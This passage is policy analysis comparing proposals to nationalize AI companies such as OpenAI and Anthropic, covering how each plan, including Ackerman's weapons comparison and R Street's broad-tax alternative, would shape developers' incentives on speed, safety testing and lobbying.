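Slowing AI is not the main goal of some supporters of public ownership, and their plans would affect developers differently before a takeover. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes public ownership if the companies fail financially, with no golden parachute for executives or investors. The new public labs would cooperate and limit the resources they spent on training, which might slow development. Before a takeover, however, the plan might speed development up. Owners could avoid nationalization by staying profitable, so they would have an extra reason to release better models quickly.

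Ackerman argues for a takeover on the grounds that AI is dangerous, comparing it to a weapon of mass destruction. If politicians acted on that argument, a more capable model would make a takeover more likely, so owners would have reason to hold back from building one and to prove that their models were safe. But Ackerman distrusts the companies and stresses that the public cannot see what happens inside the labs. Owners would therefore gain more from letting outsiders test their models than from publishing their own assurances.

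R Street rejects both full nationalization and smaller government stakes, partly because companies would compete for officials' favor. Before a takeover, that competition could lead them to divert money from both capability and safety to lobbying. R Street prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. A tax on all data centers would fit that preference better than a tax on frontier training, and it would avoid arguments over what counts as AI. But companies that store photographs or process payroll would also pay it, so the government would have to tax a lot of harmless computing to slow the most dangerous research.
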